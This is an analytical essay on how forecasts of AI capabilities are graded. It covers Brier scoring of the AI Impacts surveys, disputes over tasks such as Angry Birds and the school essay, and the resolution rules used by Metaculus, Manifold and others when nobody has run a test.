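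The grader judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He estimated from the forecasts that the researchers had expected about nine. He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

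The respondents had given only the years at which they reached 10%, 50% and 90%, so the grader rounded down to the last of these levels that they had reached by 5.5 years. If they hadn't reached even 10%, he used 10% anyway. This gave 24 tasks a forecast of 10%, seven a forecast of 50%, and poker a forecast of 90%. By his judgement, AI had met six of the 24, three of the seven, and poker. The penalties add up to

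6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 6.80,

and dividing by 32 gives his score of 0.21.

The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had put every date one and a half times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date closer by the same factor, so they seem to have been about right on the overall pace. The evidence that they knew which tasks would come first is much weaker. Someone who knew only that AI would meet ten of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Randomly shuffling the researchers' rounded forecasts among the tasks would produce a score at least as good about one time in nine. The rounding may understate how well they could tell the tasks apart, because it treats a 45% forecast the same as a 10% one.

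The undercount probably made the researchers' score look better than it should. Suppose a task was feasible but no lab had tried it, so the grader marked it as unmet. A 10% forecast for that task would score 0.01 instead of 0.81, where lower is better, while a 90% forecast would score 0.81 instead of 0.01. Of the 22 tasks he marked as unmet, 18 had a forecast of 10% and none had 90%.

The score could change a lot depending on how many tasks AI had met. If it had met 15, the top of the grader's interval, and the extra five all had forecasts of 10%, the score would be 0.34, well above what a person gets by answering 50% every time. If it had met only seven, and the three he removed all had forecasts of 10%, the score would be 0.14.

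### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at towers of blocks to destroy the pigs sheltering there. The survey asked when AI would play new levels better than the best human players. The grader found no AI win by February 2023. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same survey separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and found that only this task had missed the researchers' 90% date.

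The grader thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried. For four unmet tasks, including Angry Birds, he guessed there was a 40 to 50% chance that top labs would have done two of them by then if they had attempted the four a year earlier. This was a rough guess, made after less than 15 minutes' thought.

Smaller teams had tried. The survey's description of the task mentions a yearly contest for programs that play Angry Birds, and *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes that year's contest. Ten programs entered, many of them from universities. The best four then played against 45 people attending the conference, with ten minutes each for four new levels. All but one of the people beat every program. The best program scored 73,540 points and the best person 178,290.

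Those losses are good evidence that none of the four programs could beat the best players, but poor evidence about what a top lab could have built. The organisers gave every team a simple starter program that fires at a randomly chosen pig. On 42 levels that the teams could practise on beforehand, six of the ten entries scored lower than the starter program. One team used deep reinforcement learning, which had worked well in other games but needs many varied levels to train on. The contest's version of the game had too few, and that team's program scored zero in the competition. Stephenson and colleagues suggested using software to generate more levels, which a large lab could have done without much trouble.

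This is a case of low r in the formula for failed searches, because a small university team probably wouldn't have won even if a top lab could have. If an entry had a one-in-ten chance of revealing that a winning program was feasible, its loss should lower a 90% estimate of feasibility only to 89%.

The contest may also help explain why researchers were so confident. In 2013, half of the human players beat the best program, and in 2014 a third did. In 2015 and 2016, the best program ranked in the top eighth of human players. A respondent who knew these early results could reasonably have expected a program to beat everyone within a few years. The programs dropped in rank in 2017, at least partly because the organisers made the levels much harder and added some that required planning several shots ahead.

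Under Ana's any-system rule, the answer in early 2023 was no, as far as anyone knew, but under the survey's own rule, nobody could say. A grader can score such a case using the probability that the task was feasible, instead of choosing yes or no. If he puts that probability at 80%, the expected penalty for a 90% forecast is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is fairly good. If he marks the task as unmet, the penalty for the same forecast is 0.81, which is very bad.

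The dispute had no effect on the 2023 score. The researchers' forecast reached 90% only at six years, half a year after the grader's cut-off, so he rounded it down to 50%. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met. If he had used 90% and still marked the task as unmet, the overall score would have been 0.23.

The 2017 contest and the gradings of 2023 are much too old to settle whether AI can beat the best Angry Birds players in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter makes a win more plausible, since that benchmark also consists of unfamiliar games, but the benchmark doesn't test Angry Birds. Someone who claims that AI still can't beat the best players needs a recent contest result or a trial of a current model.

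### The school essay

The essay had to earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. The grader marked this task as unmet about three months after ChatGPT's release, which surprised several readers. His direct evidence was that a teacher had judged two history essays by ChatGPT to be below average, with marks of 9 out of 20 or lower. He also relied on the lack of public reports, because he thought somebody would have talked about it publicly by then if a fully AI-written essay had received high marks.

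This inference requires that people who see a success are likely to report it. Students who get a high mark for an AI-written essay have a strong reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means confessing to cheating. But teachers and journalists could run the experiment openly, and a few did, so the lack of reported successes was some evidence that there had been none.

A reader later pointed to essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the grader agreed that they passed. He kept the task as unmet in his published list because, by his account, Bing's AI hadn't come out by his cut-off date. He also said it would be reasonable to count it, since OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before then. Under the survey's definition, it is better to count it, because a lab that already has a working system can implement the task within a year, whether or not it has released anything.

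Counting the essay as met raises the number of tasks met from 10 to 11. The researchers' forecast for it rounds down to 10%, so its penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.24. Someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25, so this one judgement removes most of the researchers' advantage. Alexander counted the essay as met in 2023, the year by which the researchers had given it an even chance. He considered it one of their most impressive successes, although it counts as a bad miss on the rounded Brier score.

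His praise also applies to only half of the respondents. Those who answered the other form of the question gave the essay a 25% chance by 2026. Their ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, and grading them would show whether the good results of 2023 depended on which form the graders chose.

### StarCraft, sorting and Python

By 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players at StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, but not the very best. The Rethink Priorities grader first counted the task as met, then changed his mind because he decided that "the best human players" meant the champions and not professionals in general.

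Another reader thought either answer was reasonable. AlphaStar's developers had limited how many actions it could take per minute so that it couldn't win on speed alone. He argued that it could probably have beaten anyone without the limit. The task also required the system to play from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar didn't do, but he saw no reason a lab couldn't add a program to read the picture. This is a fair argument under a feasibility rule, which counts what a lab could build, but it fails under Ana's rule because nobody had shown that the improved system existed.

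The graders disagreed about what kind of system counted for the sorting task, which was to learn to sort lists much longer than any in the training data without being given the form of the solution. A researcher at AI Impacts objected to counting language models. The grader's evidence came from a different kind of system, which had sorted up to a billion numbers and was more than three times as fast as a standard method, and the researcher then deferred to him. Speed alone doesn't show that the system met the task's conditions, though, because it had to learn how to sort rather than use a method its designers supplied.

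A similar question came up over the task of writing Python code for a sorting algorithm when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. The grader had in mind Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code that includes such algorithms. He took "given" to mean what the system receives with the task, so he counted the task as met. A stricter reader would also count the training data as given and judge the task unmet.

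The effect of each dispute on the score depends entirely on the forecast:

| Task | Forecast after rounding | Grader's verdict | Score if he reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 50% | Unmet | 0.21 |
| StarCraft II | 50% | Unmet | 0.21 |
| Sorting long lists | 50% | Met | 0.21 |
| Sorting algorithm in Python | 10% | Met | 0.19 |
| School essay | 10% | Unmet | 0.24 |

The grader revised his overall score from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining a computer's moves in a game. All of the increase came from the explanation task, which he now counted as met although its forecast was 10%.

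### Poker and the survey of 2022

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated its questions word for word. The researchers surveyed now gave AI an even chance of playing poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027. The program Pluribus had already beaten top players, including a former World Series champion, in 2019. According to Alexander, all three judges who graded the tasks agreed that this met the task's requirement. AI Impacts had kept the question so that the two surveys would match.

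The same happened with tasks other than poker. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to sort unfamiliar images into classes and write the Python code in 2025, but by Alexander's grading it had learned to do both in 2021.

These may have been accidental trick questions. A respondent who knew about Pluribus might have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and concluded that the question meant something harder. Alexander tested this idea by looking at tasks that AI hadn't publicly done by the time of the survey. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months later, met five of them. The researchers had expected these five to take between four and ten years, about as long as they gave for other hard problems, and the oddness of being asked about something already done can't explain those errors.

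The researchers' forecasts look even worse under the survey's own definition, which asked only whether a leading lab that chose to build such a system would need less than a year. Alexander gives the right answer for the five tasks as three months. But if OpenAI could release a system within three months that did them, they were already feasible on the day of the survey, and the correct answer was zero. The answer depended partly on private information, though, and most of the researchers couldn't have known what OpenAI was building.

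Alexander favors the explanation that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. He connects this with *Platt's Law*, the joke that advanced AI is always about 30 years away. If respondents did only this, every forecast date would have moved later by six years between 2016 and 2022. The median date moved later by three years, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if respondents had kept their original dates. On this account, the first group did well mainly because the numbers of years people tend to pick happened to fit the progress made from 2016 to 2022.

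The account fits the median, but individual tasks varied widely. The forecast date for poker moved eight years later, while the dates moved 29 years earlier for publishable theorems and 24 years earlier for a leading mathematics competition. Researchers had evidently changed their minds about mathematics. Their answers for poker are easier to explain by ignorance, since a computer vision researcher may never have heard of Pluribus.

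Some respondents may also have disagreed with the judges. A careful person might doubt that beating champions in a series of games shows that a system could win a large tournament. The same goes for the Python task, which the graders themselves disagreed about.

Alexander's other evidence against the 2022 group is weaker than it looks. He found that nine tasks had come earlier than their forecasts and none later, but he was writing in 2023 and the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could yet have been late. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance. Alexander also judged the same 32 tasks for both surveys at the same time, yet he marked 11 as met for the first survey and nine for the second. The two tasks he graded differently were transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video. This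 inconsistency supports his own description of the grading as hard and subjective.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. It used the same definition of "feasible" and covered 39 tasks, including all 32 from 2016, whether or not AI had already done them. A forecast date in this survey is therefore not evidence that AI couldn't do the task in 2023. The dates for the 32 old tasks were on average one year earlier than in the 2022 survey, although 11 of them were later.

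The third survey also gives reason to doubt that respondents always applied the definition. They put an even chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they put the same chance at 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest that some people may have taken the question about occupations to mean adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. If respondents made the same mistake with poker or phone banking, they were predicting when companies would use such systems, and checking what is technically possible wouldn't show whether they were right.

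One of the new tasks in 2023 was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and solve one without further human input. The researchers' median estimate for this was 2050. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 open Erdős conjectures, according to the FrontierMath results. Whether this counts depends on how a grader reads the phrase "such as" in the question, which gives the Millennium Prize problems as examples. These are seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. The Erdős conjectures probably don't qualify if the phrase means problems of that standing, but if it covers any problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve, AI met the task 24 years before the median date.

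Routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, which the researchers expected in 22 years, is harder to grade. A computer can check whether the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 are correct, at least where they are written in Lean, but not whether a top journal would publish them. The task also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The main question was again when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the date given even odds had moved from 2047 to 2042. For all occupations, it was 2098. These answers predate GPT-5 and every later model, so they are poor evidence of what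 researchers think in late 2026 and even worse evidence of what AI can do.

According to Portfolio, the survey probably also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. In the third survey, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. This might not matter much for questions about adoption or social effects, but it leaves out many of the people most likely to know what the best-resourced labs could do within a year.

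## How forecasting platforms write the rule, and what they do when nobody has tested

AI Impacts could publish its surveys and leave the grading to anyone who wanted to do it later, but forecasting platforms have to give their users a result. The author of a question therefore has to decide in advance what counts as success and what happens if nobody runs the test.

### Metaculus on general AI

Two long-running Metaculus questions are about when AI will become general, meaning that one system can handle many kinds of task. About 1,700 people had answered the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), by October 2025. The harder one is about "the first general AI system". Each question has four tests. The first column below follows an early version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.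 The second follows Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a site where people bet play money on forecasts.

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
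| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on sentences where common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with the first answer |
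| Action | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

A single system has to pass all four tests. This is Dina's rule from the music example, with the extra condition that the system must be "unified", so it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. This condition excludes specialised programs joined together just for the tests.

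If one program explores every room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and a chat model passes the other three tests, the two have together passed all four, but the question stays open. Adding a switch that sends each task to the right program wouldn't help, because the chat model still couldn't explain what the game-playing program was doing. The criteria are less clear on whether a general model would count if it wrote and ran its own game-playing program.

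The current titles require the system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a model that a company keeps secret doesn't count. Despite the word "tested", the criteria also accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. The harder question can also resolve through a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he chooses. In the easier one, the same kind of panel votes only if people disagree about whether a particular system qualifies.

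The resolution date is the day somebody first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. A panel that meets in December could therefore resolve the question to a date in March. This removes some of the delay from slow testing, but only if somebody eventually does the testing or the developers vouch for their system.

Traders discussed this problem on a related Manifold market about artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One said that AI had met every requirement except the Turing test, which he considered trivial, and unification, which he considered somewhat subjective. Another replied that no system had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required degree. A third suspected that every current language model had SAT questions in its training data, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus.

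The limit on SAT exams is a reasonable precaution against memorised answers, but it could also disqualify a model that is excellent at mathematics because of what its developer trained it on. To satisfy the criteria, a company might have to train a new model without the exams, arrange a Turing test and spend time on a game from the 1980s, and it would learn little that it wanted to know. The lack of a qualifying demonstration is therefore weaker evidence against the capability than it would be for a benchmark that every company reports.

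The forecast dates fit this explanation. At the end of October 2025, the median date was October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. By 20 March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, the medians were April 2028 and August 2032, and in late July Metaculus showed August 2028 and October 2032. Over those nine months, the median for the easier question moved ten months later, while the median for the harder one moved eight months earlier.

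AI models were improving quickly at the time, so the growing delay on the easier question is probably partly due to testing. Part of the delay is also automatic, because each month without a resolution rules out the earliest dates, and this effect is larger when a question's forecast date is close. Quoting these medians as the dates when AI will first have the abilities ignores the wait for a qualifying announcement.

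### Default to no, annul, or name an evaluator

A question writer can resolve a question as no if nobody has shown an AI succeeding at the task. In the "weak AGI" market, a trader asked what would happen if nobody attempted the Turing test but some experts thought a system would pass. The creator answered that he would resolve the market as no unless he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed.

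The creator added that he basically expected AI to qualify but was betting on no because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. This was a sensible bet on how the market would resolve, and it did not imply that he thought AI lacked the abilities.

The writer can instead annul the question, so that nobody gains or loses by it. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the website AI Digest that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Four of its questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in a given area. Respondents put the chance of a higher rating for persuasion at 40%, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved.

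Binksmith and colleagues also expected to annul the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because OpenAI had changed how it rated that danger. But the question eventually resolved yes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the median forecast of 30% adds no penalty if the question is annulled and a penalty of 0.49 if it resolves yes. The decision about whether the old question still made sense therefore affected a forecaster's score more than most decisions about the evidence.

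Naming an evaluator avoids some of these arguments. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025) uses METR's published figure for time horizons, Epoch AI's figure for the ECI, and a named leaderboard for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The choice of evaluator can change the answer to a question such as whether OpenAI's model o3 had reached 20% on FrontierMath. o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's own tests, but its highest score in Epoch AI's tests was closer to 18.7%.

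The question writer must also say what happens if the evaluator publishes nothing. "Will METR report a horizon above 40 hours by December?" resolves to "no" if METR reports nothing. "If METR reports a horizon for a model released this autumn, will it be above 40 hours?" is void without a report. The conditional version is better for learning about capability, because it can't resolve to "no" just because METR was too busy or had too few hard tasks to report a horizon.

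### Pfau's market on AI forecasters

Jacob Pfau chose a more unusual fallback for Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*. The market would resolve yes if, before 2026, an AI system predicted events better than the combined forecast of Metaculus users. Any amount of software around the model was allowed. If no system did this, and nobody published a negative result in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to Pfau's own probability that an existing AI could have done it.

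He later added a more exact claim to the rule, which he would judge himself. It was that one engineer could spend four months fine-tuning a pre-2026 AI and building a harness for it, and that the result would beat the community's average Brier score over all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The market starts with Ana's any-system rule and falls back on Emil's feasibility rule. Unlike AI Impacts' definition, which allowed a leading lab a year, it specifies how much labour the imagined developer may use.

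On Manifold, a market that resolves to 80% pays people who bet on yes 80% of the full amount and people who bet on no the other 20%. Traders in Pfau's market therefore had to predict his opinion as well as the progress of AI. If s is the chance of a published success, n the chance of a late negative result that resolves the market as no, and c the credence that traders expect Pfau to state, a fair price is

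s + (1 − s − n)c.

With invented values of 10% for s, 30% for n and 70% for c, the price is 52%. The price on Manifold was 60% in late April 2025, 47% in mid-October and 51% in mid-December. None of these prices directly measures the chance that AI could beat the community. A trader who was almost certain that it could might still have paid only 51% if she expected a poor test to come out in November.

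The traders' comments were mostly about the wording. Pfau had first suggested that the AI should do better "on average for at least 50% of the questions". Another user pointed out that a comparison of averages normally covers all the questions, and Pfau agreed that his original wording implied this. The difference matters because a system that may choose which half of the questions to answer has a much easier task. Somebody else asked whether fine-tuning was allowed, and Pfau said a limited amount was.

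One trader bet on no, commenting that AI could do this in principle but it wasn't clear anybody would do it in practice. This would be a good argument if the market defaulted to no when nobody had tried. But under Pfau's fallback, the market would resolve to a high figure if nobody tried and Pfau agreed that it was possible, so the comment is closer to an argument for betting on yes.

Pfau's rule also left "negative result" undefined. Suppose a bot lost to the community in a November tournament after its maker had spent a weekend on it. The loss would be weak evidence of what an engineer could build in four months, yet it might have prevented the market from reaching that question. The rule would have been safer if it had counted a failure as a negative result only when the attempt was serious.

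Later tests are relevant to Pfau's question but don't answer it. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* (2026) reports that professional forecasters beat AI bots in a tournament between January and April 2026. The professionals are better than the Metaculus community, so a loss to them doesn't show that a bot would lose to the community. Seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, which suggests that Pfau's limit of one engineer for four months is less restrictive than it might seem.

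*AI forecasting in 2026* describes bots as nearly as accurate as the community. A graph in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) shows the same thing for models as of May 2026, but it leaves out systems with software built for forecasting. Pfau allowed such software, so the graph may understate the accuracy of the systems that count under his rule. But it also includes models released after his deadline.

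Progress on another benchmark, ForecastBench, was faster than many forecasters expected. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. Later in 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched that score. This makes it more likely that a well-built system could also beat the Metaculus community, but it is only indirect evidence about the models of 2025.

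Another market, Manifold's *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, can resolve without anyone's credence because its title says "be shown to". Its creator accepted that somebody could train an AI in 2030 on data from before 2024, test it on questions from 2024, and find that it beats the people of that time. The market would then resolve yes for 2030 only. This rule is much easier to apply than Pfau's, but it gives the date when the ability was demonstrated, not when AI gained it.

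### Panels and the judgement of friends

Some definitions are too broad to test. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel when AI will outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody is going to run that comparison for every occupation, so the question resolves by whether most panelists agree that such AI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Institute reports a median chance of 80% that they will agree on this before 2100. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement by 2050.

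Someone who gives those two answers puts the chance by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%. The 2050 date also can't be compared directly with the 2032 date for Metaculus' general AI question. A system could build the model car and pass the other three tests but still be worse than a good accountant or lawyer at accounting or law. Much of the 18-year gap could therefore come from the different definitions rather than from different views about AI.

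A panel vote also hides uncertainty. If five experts each think there is a 60% chance that a system qualifies, all five may vote yes, and the question resolves as if they were certain. If they each think the chance is 40%, all five may vote no. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* may annul his market if he is unsure whether the system that satisfies Metaculus is really general, or resolve it to the average probability from a poll of a few AI safety researchers he likes. The average would preserve their uncertainty, but it would depend on which researchers he chose.

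The researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. For tasks too expensive to test, she planned to rely on an informal panel of friends who understand current AI well, according to a January post on Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for some 20 guests, and about a 20% chance for a wedding with 100.

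In August, Cotra graded the forecasts early, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised such a party without anybody documenting it, while OpenAI's Sol rated this unlikely. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the result as unclear, because an AI might need more preparation and money to organise a party than anybody wants to put into one.

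She was much more confident that no AI had organised a wedding. Companies would make money from such a service, and she was sure she would have heard about the first one. The lack of reports of AI-organised birthday parties is weaker evidence, because a parent who gets an AI to organise one has little reason to tell researchers.

### The version of the test, the deadline and the best published score

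A question can name a benchmark and still leave room for dispute about which problems count. LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, is a collection of competitive programming problems that its organisers keep adding to. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted, at the median, that the best score on its hard problems in 2026 would be 14%. GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on an older set of the problems.

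If any version counts, the forecast was far too low. If only the current problems count, the 33% doesn't settle whether it was too low, because the older problems may be easier or GPT-5.2 may have seen some of them in training. Switching problem sets could change the result as much as testing a different model. The forecast may still prove too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. The panel was also divided, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

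The deadline can matter just as much. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, paid for forecasts of the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, as of 30 June 2022. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7%. On the day of the deadline, a paper reported that a model called Minerva had scored 50.3%.

If the Minerva paper had come out a day later, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. Because it came out on time, their forecast was about 38 percentage points too low, though Minerva's mathematical ability was the same in either case. A question writer who wants to measure ability can reduce the effect of publication dates by waiting a few months before resolving the question and counting results obtained before the deadline but published after it.

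Such close calls don't explain most errors in forecasts of AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 unambiguously resolved questions out of 111. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and none of the biggest misses seemed to result from a paper published just before the deadline.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judged forecasts by the "highest credibly claimed" score of any machine learning system, subject to rules about training data and tools. The best eligible score on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%. The paper that reported this score also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data that the rules didn't allow. Two months later, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and readers disagreed about whether it should count towards the next forecast.

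One reader objected that a calculator makes many of the problems far easier, because a program can try a thousand possible answers. He said he had ruled calculators out in a comment in early 2022, but conceded that the Metaculus version might not include the restriction. A comment is a bad place for such a rule, because a forecaster who hadn't read it might reasonably have predicted the success of a model with a calculator. Under Ana's rule, that success is also the better evidence.

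Steinhardt noted several improvements that seemed likely to raise the best score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, but they didn't affect the resolution because nobody had formally documented them. When a question asks for a number, the last published score is the default, as "no" is for a yes-or-no question.

The AI Digest survey shows how leaving out untested models can affect how accurate a forecast looks. It asked for the best score in 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. The median forecast was 1.1, close to the official answer of 1.13, but that answer came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, neither of which had been tested on the tasks, would have done better. If so, the respondents underestimated what AI could do.

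The organisers also had to find the scores that did exist. They told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 35%, because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. After the survey ended, they raised their figure for the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%. Missing a higher score, as they did with Cybench, makes AI look weaker than it is.

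A published score may not count if it is the best of several attempts. Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts, and programmers normally don't have the hidden tests needed to pick the best one. On RE-Bench, however, the organisers accepted the best of 128 attempts, because the automatic score is available during the task. The two decisions are consistent, but a forecaster who judged every model correctly could still have been wrong by several points on SWE-bench Verified if they didn't know the rule.

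Pooling results from different systems also changes the answer. The best single score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, well below the median forecast of 88%. But in Epoch AI's tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Ana could say of each of those problems that AI had solved it, while Dina would still put the best system at 80.9%.

### One outcome under each fallback rule

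Suppose again that the question is whether any AI system can transcribe the jazz trio by 31 December, and a forecaster gives a 70% chance of yes. In November, a company's internal model passes, but the company tells nobody. No one tests the best public models. The only published test is the magazine's from the spring, which an older model failed.

| Fallback rule | Resolution | Penalty for the 70% forecast |
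|---|---|---|
| Default to no | No | 0.49 |
| Annul | None | None |
| Resolver's stated probability | 60%, if that is her honest estimate | 0.01 |
| Panel vote | Yes if most members think some system could pass, otherwise no | 0.09 or 0.49 |
| Magazine's latest test, whatever its date | No | 0.49 |
| Magazine's test of a current model, if it publishes one | None | None |

The true answer under the any-system rule is yes, so the forecast should have received a penalty of 0.09. The forecaster would have received that penalty under the first four rules if the company had published convincing evidence on 30 December. Because the company chose not to publish, a default "no" adds 0.40 to her penalty, although her judgement of the technology was exactly as good.

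The 0.01 for the stated probability is the squared gap between 70% and 60%. The expected-penalty method from the Angry Birds example would give 0.25 instead. That method adds 0.24 to everyone's penalty on this question, so it doesn't change who did best. The choice of method does matter if the grader compares this score with those from questions that resolved yes or no.

Forecasters should also adjust their forecasts to the rule. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some system can do a task and, if one can, a 40% chance that somebody publishes a success in time. Suppose also that nobody publishes failures. If the question resolves "no" by default, the best forecast is 20%. If the author annuls questions without a published success, the question can only resolve "yes", and the best forecast is close to 100%. Neither figure is the probability that AI can do the task, which is 50% in both cases.

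Having the resolver state a probability brings the best forecast closest to the chance that some system can do the task, provided that she judges probabilities well. If she sees no published success, she should lower her estimate of that chance from 50% to 37.5%. With a 20% chance of a published success, the forecaster's best estimate of the final value is then 20% + 80% × 37.5% = 50%, which matches the chance that some system can do the task. If a panel voted instead and its members all made the same calculation, they would vote no whenever there was no published success, because 37.5% is below half. The best forecast would again be 20%.

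The rules also give people different incentives to run a test. Under a default "no", anyone who has bet on yes gains from a successful demonstration. But on Pfau's market, four months of an engineer's time cost far more than anyone could win in play money. His fallback removed the need for that expense, but it also gave people who had bet on no a reason to publish a cheap, unsuccessful test in the autumn. Annulment rewards people who expect to lose if they can prevent a test.

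Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They forecast a best score of 62%, and the published result was 82%. Their suspicion was understandable, but it led them to underestimate what companies would publish. OpenAI had even more influence over the outcome of the survey's questions about danger ratings, because it tested the models, decided the ratings and could abolish the categories.

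Resolvers can have conflicts of interest too. Pfau promised not to trade in his market, whereas the creator of the "weak AGI" market bet on no and reserved the final decision for himself. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland decided the resolutions for the AI Digest survey and also made forecasts, but kept his name off the leaderboard. Anonymity removes the temptation to win in public, but a resolver could still lean towards the answer he had predicted, so he still needs to publish the reasons for each decision.

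People who know the result of a private test have another advantage. A commenter on Steinhardt's post knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did and declined to forecast that question. Another reader argued that prediction markets should welcome insider trading because it makes forecasts more accurate. A third replied that people who had promised to keep the result secret were obliged not to trade on it. Keeping the score secret meant that the other forecasters had to predict a result somebody had already measured.

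## Bets and public claims that AI cannot do something

Forecasting platforms write down their criteria before the deadline. A critic who claims in an article that AI can't do something usually gives no such criteria, so when a newer system succeeds, people argue about what the critic meant. People who make a bet have to agree on more of the criteria in advance, though they seldom agree on all of them.

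### The GPT-3 failures of 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a user types. Three months later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They claimed both that its answers about the world were too unreliable to trust and that it had learned only correlations between words and understood nothing about the things the words describe. Wrong answers are direct evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

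OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their prompts and they judged the results. In one prompt, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the text with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

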